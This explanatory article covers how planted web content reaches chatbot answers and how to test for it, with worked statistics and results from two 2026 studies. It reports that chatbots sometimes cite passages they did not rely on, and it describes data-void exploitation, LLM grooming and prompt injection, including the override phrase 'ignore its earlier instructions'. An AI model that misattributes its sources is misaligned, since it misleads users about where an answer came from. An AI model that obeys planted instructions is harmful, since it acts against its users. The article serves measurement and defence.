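# Testing whether planted web content influences chatbot answers, and how source weighting interacts with safety training

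## How does a web page reach a chatbot's answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn how to continue a piece of writing from an enormous amount of text. Much of that text comes from the web, and the main chatbots can also search the web while they answer. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to get a statement into a chatbot's answers. Propagandists, sellers and pranksters try it, and researchers and journalists do it to test whether it works, as a BBC reporter did with a hoax about eating hot dogs. *Planted content* is material that someone puts on the web so that a chatbot will pick it up, whatever the motive.

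A page can get into an answer by two routes. On the *search path*, the chatbot finds and reads the page while it is answering. On the *training path*, the model learned from text that included the page, perhaps a year before anyone asked the question.

### The search path

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) outlines the process that most systems that search follow. The system rewrites the user's question as search queries, a search engine returns candidate pages, another program rescores them, and the language model writes an answer from the passages that remain. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before any of this happens, the model has to call the search tool.

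Chatbots often answer without searching the web. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information or on something outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 6% of the ChatGPT replies and under 3% of the Claude replies involved a web search, although the share was rising on all four services.

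The researchers then sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of such a gap comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places ahead of every conversation. When the researchers gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634. GPT-5.3-chat never searched for more than 169 under any of the instructions, so most of the difference comes from the models. Two chatbots can therefore give different results in a test of planted content because only one of them searched the web.

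When a model searches the web, it rarely uses the user's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. The user's approximate location and saved memories can also shape those queries. Google calls its version "query fan-out". For example, a question about a weedy lawn may trigger simultaneous searches for herbicides, chemical-free weed removal and weed prevention.

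Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser between March and July 2026. In every run whose queries they could see, the quick-reply settings of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched for something other than the user's exact wording. When the question was in Chinese, about two-thirds of the runs searched only in English. A slower setting, GPT-5.4 Thinking, averaged almost twelve queries per answer over three rounds of searching. A tester's question is therefore a poor record of what the search engine received.

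Each query returns a short list of pages. The table shows Amani and colleagues' figures for the four services. The first column comes from their controlled test with 1,000 prompts, and the others from the donated conversations.

| Service | Prompts that led to a search, of 1,000 | Queries per searched prompt | Pages returned per searched prompt | Share of returned pages that the answer linked to |
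|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 140 | 3.1 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 825 | 1.8 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 766 | 4.6 | 41 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 584 | 2.6 | 14 | 34.1% |

A page that a chatbot's search doesn't retrieve has almost no chance of being linked in the answer. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent commercial questions to several engines through their APIs and logged what each search returned. ChatGPT linked only to pages that its own search had retrieved. Those pages were rarely among the Google or Bing results, so a page's rank on an ordinary search engine is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT retrieved it.

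Next, the system ranks and filters the search results. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks results by multiple factors meant to favor relevant and reliable information. Anthropic says that recent Claude models can write and run a small program that sorts through the results and passes only the relevant parts to the context window, the text the model processes as it writes its answer. A search can therefore retrieve a page whose content never reaches the model. Outsiders see little of this stage and have to infer it from the answers.

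Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches links. For GPT-5.5's quick-reply setting, Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidate pages per answer and six or seven cited pages, including supporting pages grouped behind a displayed source.

### The training path

A developer trains a model on text collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. Training on a passage slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model, but doesn't store the passage as a document the model can look up later. Months usually pass between the cutoff and the model's release, so a page published today can influence only later models this way. Any effect lasts as long as people use the model, even if the page is deleted.

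An answer from training also shows the user no sources, and the model has no record of which pages a fact came from. Links in an answer are not quite proof of a search. Amani and colleagues found that, depending on the service, up to 5% of the linked addresses were absent from the search results, which suggests that the model had produced them from memory.

Training and search can both shape a single answer. Chen and Koudas collected daily answers to questions about home internet in the United States for 90 days, and 46% of the brand mentions in ChatGPT's answers had no supporting page. They also found that ChatGPT writes brands it already knows into its search queries, so training affects what the search finds. Those brands were large, familiar companies. In a second collection, about small makers of business software, the models barely knew the brands, and a brand held a stable position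 only where the search found evidence about it. The models would know an invented name no better than those small firms, and possibly less well. Unless the page containing the name is old enough to have entered the training data, the name can reach an answer only through search.

The same page can reach a chatbot's answer through both training and retrieval. Google tells website owners that its generative models use publicly accessible content to learn patterns and to ground their responses.

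### Cited, used, listed, absent

Suppose someone invents a board game called Tarnwick and puts up a single web page describing its 43 wooden pieces. A user then asks a chatbot what Tarnwick is. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, distinguish four outcomes for such a page. The page is *cited* if the answer mentions the 43 pieces and links to the page, and *used* if the answer mentions the pieces without a link. It is *listed* if the answer links to it but contains nothing from it, and *absent* if the answer neither links to it nor contains anything from it.

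Many studies are looser and count any link as a citation, which hides the difference between the first outcome and the third. For example, a chatbot might reply that Tarnwick is a board game in which players take turns, and link to the page. The page may contain that sentence, but players take turns in nearly every board game. A model could write the sentence from the question and general knowledge, then attach the nearest available source, so the link alone does not show where the sentence came from.

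Small models, at least, do sometimes link to passages they did not rely on. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested an open model with seven billion parameters and three search agents trained from it. On questions with Wikipedia sources, roughly one cited sentence in seven pointed to a passage the model had not relied on. On a set of ordinary web passages, the original model's rate was 2.9%. Rewarding the agents for correct answers did not make their links more likely to point to passages they had used. An earlier experiment, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), put the share of unused passages among links as high as 57%. These figures don't transfer directly to the large commercial chatbots, whose inner workings are harder to probe, but they are reason enough to treat a link as a clue to what shaped an answer rather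 than as proof.

Conversely, a page can influence an answer that doesn't link to it. If the chatbot says Tarnwick has 43 pieces and shows no source, the number still came from the only page that has it, or from a copy of that page. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and checked each against the pages that the search had returned. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't link to. Another 15 to 20% matched no page that the researchers could find, and these claims were the least accurate.

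Older data show the same gap. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025, given by models that have since been replaced. Perplexity's model visited around ten relevant pages per question and linked to three or four. OpenAI's models appeared to link to nearly everything they had read, but the researchers suspected that the logs left out pages the models had read without linking to them.

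*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) treats being chosen as a source and contributing to the answer's text as two separate things to measure. The Tarnwick page shows why a test needs to measure both. The link shows that the system selected the page, and the figure of 43 shows that some of its content reached the answer.

### Data voids, LLM grooming and GEO

Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, use the term *data void* for a search term on which web content is scarce, missing altogether or "deeply problematic." Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the paper concerned ordinary web search. One example is Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that hardly anyone had looked up before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. In the first hours little reliable information existed, and people with a political agenda got a false story about the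 gunman's motive onto the first page of results. Golebiewski and boyd argued that removing such pages does not solve the problem, because new ones can fill the same gap, and that somebody has to supply good material. Guerra and colleagues think that chatbots make the problem worse. Readers of a search results page can at least see that the sources are an odd mix of blogs and forums, while a fluent answer hides how thin the evidence was. An invented test topic like Tarnwick is a data void by construction, which makes it easy to trace but a poor guide to subjects on which thousands of good pages exist.

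*LLM grooming* means publishing in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve a chosen narrative. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the term comes from the American Sunlight Project, which warned that a pro-Russian group of websites known as the Pravda network was likely flooding the data on which models train. That warning concerned the training path, but later writers have used the term more broadly. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) applies it to a test in which chatbots repeated the network's claims and often linked to its articles, which points to the search path at least as much as the training path. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which audits chatbots and sells AI developers a product for blocking false claims. The term "grooming" describes what a publisher is trying to do, so its use doesn't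 establish whether the attempt worked or by which route.

*Generative engine optimization*, or GEO, is commercial or experimental work to make content appear in chatbots' answers, much as search engine optimization aims at a high rank in a list of results. Liu and colleagues describe firms that write material for clients, coordinate its publication and monitor what chatbots then produce. The material doesn't have to be false, but the same service can be used to spread false claims. How well GEO works is disputed. Google tells website owners that many of the suggested "hacks" are ineffective, but it also has an interest in discouraging people from gaming its results. Chen and Koudas don't share that interest, and their evidence leans the same way. They compared pages of the same website to see why ChatGPT linked to some more often than others. The measured properties of the pages explained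 2.8% of the variation, while what the search happened to retrieve explained 32%.

### Claims and instructions

A planted page can contain a false statement or an instruction to the model. The Tarnwick page makes a claim, and a chatbot that repeats the 43 pieces has used the page as evidence, which is what a search tool is for. In *prompt injection*, someone plants text written as though it came from the user or the developer, telling the model to do something, such as ignore its earlier instructions. Liu and colleagues separate the two in their experiments and publish only material that reads as ordinary evidence.

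Prompt injection and planted claims also need different remedies. A developer can train a model never to follow instructions from a web page, but a model that obeys this rule perfectly will still repeat a false number from one. To avoid that, it would have to judge whether the page is credible. The term "planted content" covers only claims, and we can learn little about them from the evidence on prompt injection.

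### Where safety training can act

After the main training run, developers give a model *safety training* so that it refuses some requests, adds warnings, corrects errors and follows the company's rules. In a common form, people or other models grade sample answers, and the training makes answers like the higher-graded ones more likely. Safety training changes how the model tends to respond, but it doesn't change what is on the web or how the search engine, a separate program, ranks pages.

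Those habits could affect planted content at several points, starting with whether the chatbot answers at all. A *non-response*, in which the chatbot declines or talks past the question, can neither pass on a planted claim nor correct one. Training can also influence the choice of sources, through the queries the model writes and the pages it relies on among those it receives. It can also affect the wording of the answer. A chatbot that has read the Tarnwick page may state the 43 pieces as fact, or add a *flag*, a note that only one unconfirmed page mentions the game. If the chatbot has grounds to call a claim false, it may *debunk* it.

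Guerra and colleagues found some warning in 26.8% of the cases in which a chatbot cited or used one of their planted pages. Safety training may not account for all of those warnings, or for their absence in the other cases, because a line in the system prompt can also make a model more cautious. The company can change that line overnight without retraining the model.

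## How can a test show that an answer came from a planted page?

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, put a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never happened. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Landymore reports in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results all repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

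The hoax shows that one page can be enough to change a chatbot's answer. Germain had made up the championship, so a chatbot that reported his victory almost certainly got it from his page or a copy. A second invented topic, traffic officers who hula-hoop, supports the same conclusion. When the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched Google for it during the interview, the AI Overview described officers who existed only on Germain's website. Her search also makes it unlikely that the chatbots were drawing on information about Germain as a user. Both topics were easy targets, however. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Google's search data for the hot-dog topic was a flat line.

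Neither the interview nor Landymore's report gives a rate or the number of times Germain asked each chatbot. Claude's good result could rest on one question or on fifty, and Claude may not have searched the web at all. A chatbot asked to name the best hot-dog eaters in journalism might invent a few, and without answers from before the page went up, we can't tell how often. The test also had no control topic, meaning a similar topic without a planted page. After some chatbots noted that the ranking might be a joke, Germain edited the page mid-test to deny this, and the notes seemed to stop. We have no counts from before and after the edit, so chance could explain the difference.

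Reporters don't need these numbers to write a news story about what can happen, but anyone who wants to know how often it happens, or whether a company has fixed it, needs them.

### Would the answer have been the same without the page?

A planted page influenced an answer if the answer would have been different without it. Nobody can observe this for a single answer, because the page is either online or not when the chatbot replies. Chatbots also vary their answers to the same question. A test therefore compares how often a particular claim appears across many answers collected with the page online and many collected without it.

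Before a planted page exists, a chatbot can't draw on it or correctly link to it, so the baseline for links is zero. But the chatbot could still produce the page's content by guessing or by finding it elsewhere. To show that the page changed the chatbot's answers, a tester therefore has to know what the chatbot would have said without it.

*User First Intelligence* (2026) analyzes a website with a separate page for each of 372 geographic codes. AI answers cited many of the site's pages. But the researchers withdrew their planned comparison group of codes without pages, so they do not claim that publishing a page had any effect.

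### Markers and server logs

A *marker* is an invented name, phrase or figure that a tester places in a page so they can recognize it in an answer. The figure of 43 wooden pieces is a marker for Tarnwick, the invented board game. Guerra and colleagues chose three to five markers for each of their pages.

A good marker is hard to guess. Suppose a model with no information about Tarnwick guesses the number of pieces, and says 43 in one of every hundred answers. If a second marker is just as hard to guess and the guesses are unrelated, both will appear by accident in only one of every ten thousand answers. But testers usually count an answer that contains *any* of their markers, which makes accidental matches more common. With five markers that each have a 1% chance of appearing by accident, almost 5% of answers would contain at least one.

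The question can also put a marker into the answer. If someone asks about Tarnwick, the reply "I can't find a game called Tarnwick" contains the name but shows no influence. Guerra and colleagues did not count terms that an answer echoed from the question. Liu and colleagues' markers include the name of an invented concept and, for a page on whether AI will replace junior programmers, the phrase "junior developers", which almost any answer to that question could contain. They counted a marker only when they could attribute it to their own page, and their low rate for the programming topic suggests that they did not count the phrase alone. Still, this rule leaves much to the coder's judgment.

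A text search can easily find "43 pieces", but it may miss a paraphrase such as "forty-three bits of carved wood." Liu and colleagues searched for exact matches and then had two authors review possible paraphrases. Guerra and colleagues used ChatGPT-5.2 as a judge, after trying four models on 38 answers that a person had already checked. Only three of the 38 contained content from a planted page. ChatGPT-5.2 found all three and Claude found two, but we can't conclude much about the models from a difference of one answer. In the main study, a researcher checked every answer the judge had flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover anything the judge missed.

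The same study applied its marker check only to answers that neither cited nor listed the page. The researchers coded an answer as cited if its text linked to the page. They didn't check separately whether these answers used content from the page, so some may only have listed it.

Server logs can provide a second trace. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), the researchers planted codes in pages on their own websites and read every request in the server's log, so they could see whether a service had fetched a page before it answered. On other people's websites they could see only the answers, and they could check just two of their findings that way. Each question included the page's address, so the tests measure how a chatbot reads a page, not whether it would find one. A log entry also can't show that the model used the fetched page.

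### The check before publication

In a *prior-presence check*, the tester asks chatbots and search engines about the topic before publishing anything. If they already return the topic or its markers, the tester needs a different topic or different markers.

Liu and colleagues turn this check into a number that they call prior knowledge density, or PKD. For a topic *t* and *N* chatbots:

PKD(*t*) = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

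Here *S* is 1 if a chatbot gives a substantive answer about the topic before publication, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is substantive if it contains at least one factual claim specific to the topic, whether or not the claim is true, so the check also catches a chatbot that makes things up. If three of ten chatbots describe Tarnwick before anyone has published a page about it, Tarnwick's PKD is 0.3.

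For subjects that people already discuss online, the researchers instead check whether each answer contains any of the markers. They accept a topic or a set of markers if the PKD is below 0.05. With ten chatbots, the PKD can only be a multiple of 0.1, so all ten have to score zero. The researchers also look for the markers with ordinary web searches.

Before publishing their planted pages, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 23 of their 56 topics. In 17 cases it denied knowledge of the topic or rejected the claim. In the other six it connected the topic to something real, and three of those answers contained unsupported claims. The paper reports a 0% success rate before publication, but this is true by definition because no answer can cite, use or list a page that doesn't exist yet. The three answers with unsupported claims are more informative, because a careless coder could mistake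 answers like them for the effect of a page. The baseline covers only one of the three chatbots in the study.

### Topics that never get a page

A baseline can go out of date if a company releases a new model, changes its search engine or rewrites the system prompt in the weeks between the first and second rounds of questions. If the chatbot becomes more likely to guess in that time, markers will appear more often whether or not the page had any effect.

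A control topic helps to separate the planted page's effect from other causes. The tester invents a second board game, Quillmoor, and writes down its markers, including a set of 37 pieces, but never publishes them. The tester then asks the same chatbots about both games on the same days. Any rise for Quillmoor comes from guessing, changes in the chatbot or mistakes in coding the answers, so the tester can subtract it from the rise for Tarnwick, the game on the planted page.

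The topic with a published page and the control topic have to be alike for the comparison to work. If the tester picks the more promising topic for the page, the two differ before the test begins, so it is safer to invent both topics first and toss a coin to decide which one gets the page. The page should not mention the control. Using several pairs of topics makes one odd name matter less.

Neither university team included topics with no planted page. The closest was a group of 15 topics whose pages Guerra and colleagues published but deliberately did not submit to search engines. None of the answers cited, used or listed those pages. Liu and colleagues relied on the check before publication. This is reasonable for elaborate invented names and figures, which a model would hardly ever produce by chance, but weaker for opinions, common phrases and round numbers.

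### Asking the questions and coding the answers

A chatbot can learn about Tarnwick from the tester. If a tester mentions the 43 pieces in one question, the number is still in the context window for later questions in the same conversation. Some chatbots also carry information from one conversation to the next. Testers therefore start a new session for every question and turn off memory where they can. Guerra and colleagues turned off both of ChatGPT's memory features, one for saved facts and one for earlier chats.

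They also asked the same questions every day to see whether the outcomes settled. Over the last five days, 23% to 34% of topics, depending on the chatbot, changed at least once between cited, listed and absent. The researchers took their final set of answers 25 days after launch, when more than 80% of outcomes on each chatbot matched the previous run. A tester who asked only once could have recorded either a success or a failure for many of these topics. Testers should also fix the number of questions in advance, because they may otherwise be tempted to stop after a lucky run.

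Someone then has to decide which answers contain a marker, such as whether "about forty wooden pieces" counts as 43. A coder who knows that the page was online when the answer was given may be more inclined to count it. In *blind coding*, the coder doesn't know whether an answer came before or after publication, or whether its topic had a planted page. Dates and links therefore have to be removed before the coder sees the text.

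Two people should code each answer separately and then compare their results. When markers are rare, raw agreement can be high by chance. Two coders who each picked a random 3% of answers would still agree on about 94% of them, because they would both leave most answers unmarked. Researchers often report a statistic that corrects for this chance agreement.

In Liu and colleagues' study, two authors judged the answers independently, although the paper doesn't say they were blind to the condition. They counted a disputed answer from before publication as prior knowledge and a disputed marker after publication as absent. This way of settling their remaining disagreements made an effect harder to find.

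### Cite rate and marker appearance rate

Once the answers are coded, two fractions summarize them:

Cite rate = answers that link to at least one planted page / all collected answers

Marker appearance rate = answers whose text contains at least one marker / all collected answers

Each rate counts an answer once, even if the answer has five links to planted pages or five markers. Either rate can be the higher one, because an answer can link to a planted page without using its content, or use the content without linking to the page. Neither rate measures whether a reader believed the answer.

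The choice of denominator can change the cite rate a great deal. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues collected 1,004 answers in the week after publication, and 176 of them linked to a planted page, a cite rate of 17.5%. They also report rates that count answers only from the first day such a link appeared for each combination of chatbot and topic. This leaves 375 answers, including all 176 with links, and raises the cite rate to 47%.

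Both figures are correct. The lower one describes what users would have seen over the whole week. The higher one describes how often a chatbot linked to a page once it had started, so it leaves out every combination that never produced a link. It also includes the first link, which was guaranteed because counting began there. A headline that gives only the higher figure will make planting look more reliable than it was.

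### How much can chance explain?

If 12 of 100 answers contain a marker, 8 or 15 of the next 100 might contain it. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range for the true rate, which is the rate the tester would approach by asking repeatedly under the same conditions. If many testers each calculated a 95% interval from their own sample, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

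The usual textbook formula takes the observed rate *p* from *n* answers and adds and subtracts a margin of 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It fails badly when *p* is zero, because the margin is then zero too, which would imply that 35 answers without a marker prove that one could never appear.

The Wilson interval avoids this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which warns against the textbook method for samples under a few hundred, explains how it works. Instead of estimating the spread from the observed rate, Wilson's method considers each possible true rate and the spread that *it* would produce. The interval contains every true rate for which the observed result lies within 1.96 of its standard errors. Solving for the two ends gives:

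[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The Wilson interval never goes below 0% or above 100%, and its center is slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate is. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 30 cases and a success rate of 88%. The textbook interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, and Wilson's from 71.9% to 95.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on artificial and real evaluation data and recommends Wilson's for yes-or-no outcomes.

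With no hits, the upper end simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). Liu and colleagues found no markers in 35 answers from Perplexity about their invented concept, so the upper end is 3.84/38.84, or 9.9%. A direct calculation gives a similar result. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of finding no markers in 35 answers would be 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance would be about one in six.

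A chatbot's failure to repeat a planted claim can mean very little if it was asked only a few times. If Germain had asked Claude five times and never seen the hoax, the true rate at which Claude repeated it could still have been as high as 43%. A tester needs 381 answers without a single repetition to bring that upper limit below 1%. The same problem affects checks made before the page is published. If ten chatbots each answer once and none knows the topic, the average rate at which they know it could still be as high as 28%.

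All of these figures assume that the answers are independent, but repeated answers about one page are not. Some topics work well and others fail, whatever the question. In Guerra and colleagues' statistical model, differences between topics accounted for almost 37% of the variation that the study's other factors left unexplained. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of independent answers is to divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers per topic and *r* is the correlation between answers on the same topic. With ten topics, ten answers on each and a correlation of 0.3, 100 answers carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

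The precision of a result also depends on whether the tester wants to generalize about answers or about topics. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test with ten topics, their interval was 30.4% to 34.4% for the share of answers with a link, but 59.6% to 98.2% for the share of topics that would produce any link or marker. Asking more questions about the same ten topics would narrow the first interval but do little to narrow the second.

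### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks one chatbot about Tarnwick 100 times before publishing the page and 100 times afterward. The tester asks about Quillmoor, the control, equally often over the same days. These are the invented results for marker appearance, with Wilson intervals in brackets:

| Topic | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick, page published | 0 of 100 (0–3.7%) | 12 of 100 (7.0–19.8%) | +12 points |
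| Quillmoor, never published | 0 of 100 (0–3.7%) | 1 of 100 (0.2–5.4%) | +1 point |

One answer gave Quillmoor 37 pieces. No page contains that number, so the chatbot must have guessed it. The best estimate is that one of Tarnwick's 12 points would also have appeared without the page:

Effect = (12 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 11 percentage points

Researchers call this a *difference in differences*. It assumes that, without the page, the rate for Tarnwick would have changed as much as the rate for Quillmoor did. The tester can't verify this assumption, but it would be more believable if several control topics all stayed near zero.

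The 11-point estimate is also uncertain, because each of the four rates behind it is uncertain. Combining their intervals gives a range of roughly 3 to 20 points. The page very probably affected this chatbot's answers, but the effect could be small or fairly large. With only one published topic, the result is even weaker evidence about other invented games. The effect is also an average, so the tester can't identify which of the 12 answers was accidental.

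### Taking the page down

The tester can also delete the page and compare answers from before and after. Suppose the markers appear after publication and fade after deletion, while answers on the control topic don't change. A coincidental change in the chatbot is then a poor explanation, because it would have to start around the time the tester published the page and end around the time the tester deleted it.

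But markers can persist after deletion even when the page was their only source, because search engines keep stored copies and other websites may have repeated the text. Liu and colleagues deleted their pages after the eleventh day of one experiment and kept asking their questions for four more days. Links to the pages became less common, but Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was still linking to them at the end. Deletion would have been a poor test for the hot-dog hoax once the news was out, because Germain's own BBC article and several blogs had repeated the ranking.

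A tester can also change a page instead of removing it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* did this on its own websites. If the Tarnwick page goes from 43 pieces to 57 and the answers change to match, they must be drawing on the new version. If they still give 43, they may come from a stored copy or from somewhere else. The model could also have learned the old number in training, which takes other tests to establish.

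### The ethics of planting pages

The test puts false statements where strangers may read them, and it works best when a chatbot repeats them. The main safeguard is to choose a topic where a false answer would hurt nobody. Germain thought it was ethically doubtful to have chatbots call him the best technology reporter, so he looked for a sillier topic. He used other journalists' real names only with their permission.

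The two university teams set different limits on the topics they would test. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people. Guerra and colleagues included health and politics but tried to keep the claims harmless. They drafted 90 topics and kept 56. They rejected one because it promoted an invented medical regimen, and dropped conspiracy stories that overlapped with existing ones, such as claims about hidden vaccine side effects.

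Some of the remaining topics are still debatable. One of Guerra and colleagues' pages suggested that audits of election technology allow hidden vote manipulation. Liu and colleagues published pages about real travel destinations that included claims about pollution and poor restaurant hygiene. They used these claims as markers without checking whether they were true, and a traveler or restaurant owner could have taken them seriously. Using entirely fictional subjects avoids this problem, but we learn less about how chatbots handle real ones.

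Testers can also limit how many people see the pages. Guerra and colleagues didn't promote theirs, and they took them offline after the study. Liu and colleagues committed to deleting the posts under their control within four weeks of each phase, and they added a research label to any they could still edit. They later asked the chatbots again to see whether the material persisted. They could only request the removal of posts that a commercial service had published for them. Deleting a post also doesn't remove copies that someone has already collected to train a model.

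Liu and colleagues sent their findings to the companies behind all ten chatbots, and six acknowledged the reports. Guerra and colleagues reported a different problem to OpenAI, which was that ChatGPT's website exposed details of its internal searches to any logged-in user. OpenAI first classified the report as informational, and later confirmed that some of the exposure was unintended.

Company rules also complicate this research. According to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026), Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. A researcher who plants a harmless page is arguably making such an attempt, even if the purpose is to measure and report the weakness.

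Publishing the results is also risky, since a detailed method can help someone with worse intentions. Liu and colleagues withheld the templates they used to write their posts, while Guerra and colleagues released their code and pages so that others could check the work. Both papers describe their invented topics, so those topics are now on the web, and anyone repeating the tests will have to invent new ones.

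## What did controlled tests with invented topics find?

Two university teams published controlled tests of planted pages in October 2026. At New York University Abu Dhabi, Guerra and colleagues put up one page for each of 56 topics and asked three chatbots about them. At Fudan University in Shanghai, Liu and colleagues published several pages per topic and followed ten chatbots. Both teams found that chatbots often link to a planted page when little else on the web covers the subject, but how often they did so varied widely with the topic, the chatbot and whether a search could find the page.

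### One page for each of 56 topics

For ten of their topics, Guerra and colleagues attached an invented detail to a real event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. For others, they coined a term, gave an outdated word a new meaning or renamed a familiar idea. The rest were conspiracy claims, for example that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside.

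The team asked about each of the 56 topics in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. It put all three versions to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on the same day, which produced 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. The team coded 144 of these answers as citing the page, five as using it and seven as listing it.

The pages also differed in *visibility*, which here means how established the website was and whether the team had helped search engines find the page. The table shows how many answers cited, used or listed a planted page at each level of visibility.

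| Chatbot | High visibility (20 topics) | Medium visibility (21 topics) | Low visibility (15 topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 0 of 45 |
| Gemini | 47 of 60 (78%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 0 of 45 |
| Sonar Pro | 31 of 60 (52%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 0 of 45 |
| All three | 101 of 180 (56%) | 55 of 189 (29%) | 0 of 135 |

Without the low-visibility pages, the overall rate rises from 31% to 42.3%, or 156 of 369 answers. Neither figure measures how often planting works in general, because both depend on the mix of pages the researchers chose. The rate might have been near 56% with only high-visibility pages, and would have been zero with only low-visibility pages.

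The low-visibility pages are the near-control group mentioned earlier. They were online, but the chatbots' searches probably never found them, so hits among those 135 answers would have suggested lucky guesses or coding mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the paper doesn't describe randomly assigning topics to visibility levels. The comparison also can't show how a chatbot would treat a page on an obscure website after finding it.

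Counting topics instead of answers makes the result look stronger. Of the 41 topics with a high- or medium-visibility page, 33 had at least one hit among their nine answers. Someone who asks about one of these topics once is less likely to see the planted page than someone who asks nine times in different ways.

### Which factors mattered?

To separate the factors, the team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A page that appears in 20% of answers has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In outline, the model is:

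log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = baseline + visibility + topic type + page styling + chatbot + tone + subject area + *u*

Here *p* is the probability that the planted page appears in an answer, and each term raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds. The last term, *u*, has a separate value for each topic, because answers about the same topic are not independent.

Visibility had the strongest effect. The paper compares each level with the average of all three and reports 17.5 times the odds for high visibility, 3.4 times for medium and 0.02 times for low. We shouldn't take the size of these figures too literally, because low-visibility pages never appeared. The data therefore can't show how small their odds were, and the average depends on those odds. High visibility had about five times the odds of medium visibility after allowing for the other factors, and this comparison avoids the problem.

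The type of topic mattered too. Planted pages appeared in 44 of 90 answers about details attached to real events, and in 19 of 99 answers about conspiracy claims. The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: search engines may favor recent material, and loaded questions may trigger a model's safeguards.

The controlled tests found no clear effect of page styling. The team chose five page properties that had gone with more retrieval or citation by ChatGPT in an earlier sample. It gave all five to 46 of the planted pages and none to the other ten. In a direct comparison, the styled pages had about 0.8 times the odds of the plain ones, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.4, so the true effect could range from a halving of the odds to a moderate gain. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the team used an approximate fitting method of a kind that tends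 to understate uncertainty.

The regression also showed no large average difference between the three chatbots. Gemini's rate was twice ChatGPT's for high-visibility pages but a third of ChatGPT's for medium-visibility ones, so the two differences nearly cancel. The regression had no term that let the effect of visibility vary by chatbot. On ChatGPT, high-visibility pages did no better than medium-visibility ones.

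The tone of the question made a small difference at most. The planted page appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to skeptical ones. Skepticism may have helped a little, but chance could also explain the differences. When the team rewrote the neutral questions to include more of each page's vocabulary, the rate rose from 31% to 39%.

Much of the remaining variation came from the topics themselves. The regression estimates the variance of *u* at 1.9, which is a standard deviation of 1.38. If one topic's page has a 50% chance of appearing, the chance would be about 80% for a topic one standard deviation easier and about 20% for a topic one standard deviation harder. In the logistic model, the variance due to chance within a topic is fixed at π²/3, or 3.29, so topics account for 1.9/(1.9 + 3.29) of the remaining variation, which is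 the 37% mentioned earlier.

Results differed sharply between two high-visibility topics. One planted page described green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi as coordinated political branding, and all nine answers about the jackets included the planted page's content or linked to it. None of the nine answers about a supposed return of infrared phone transfer included or linked to the page planted on that topic. The study can't explain the difference.

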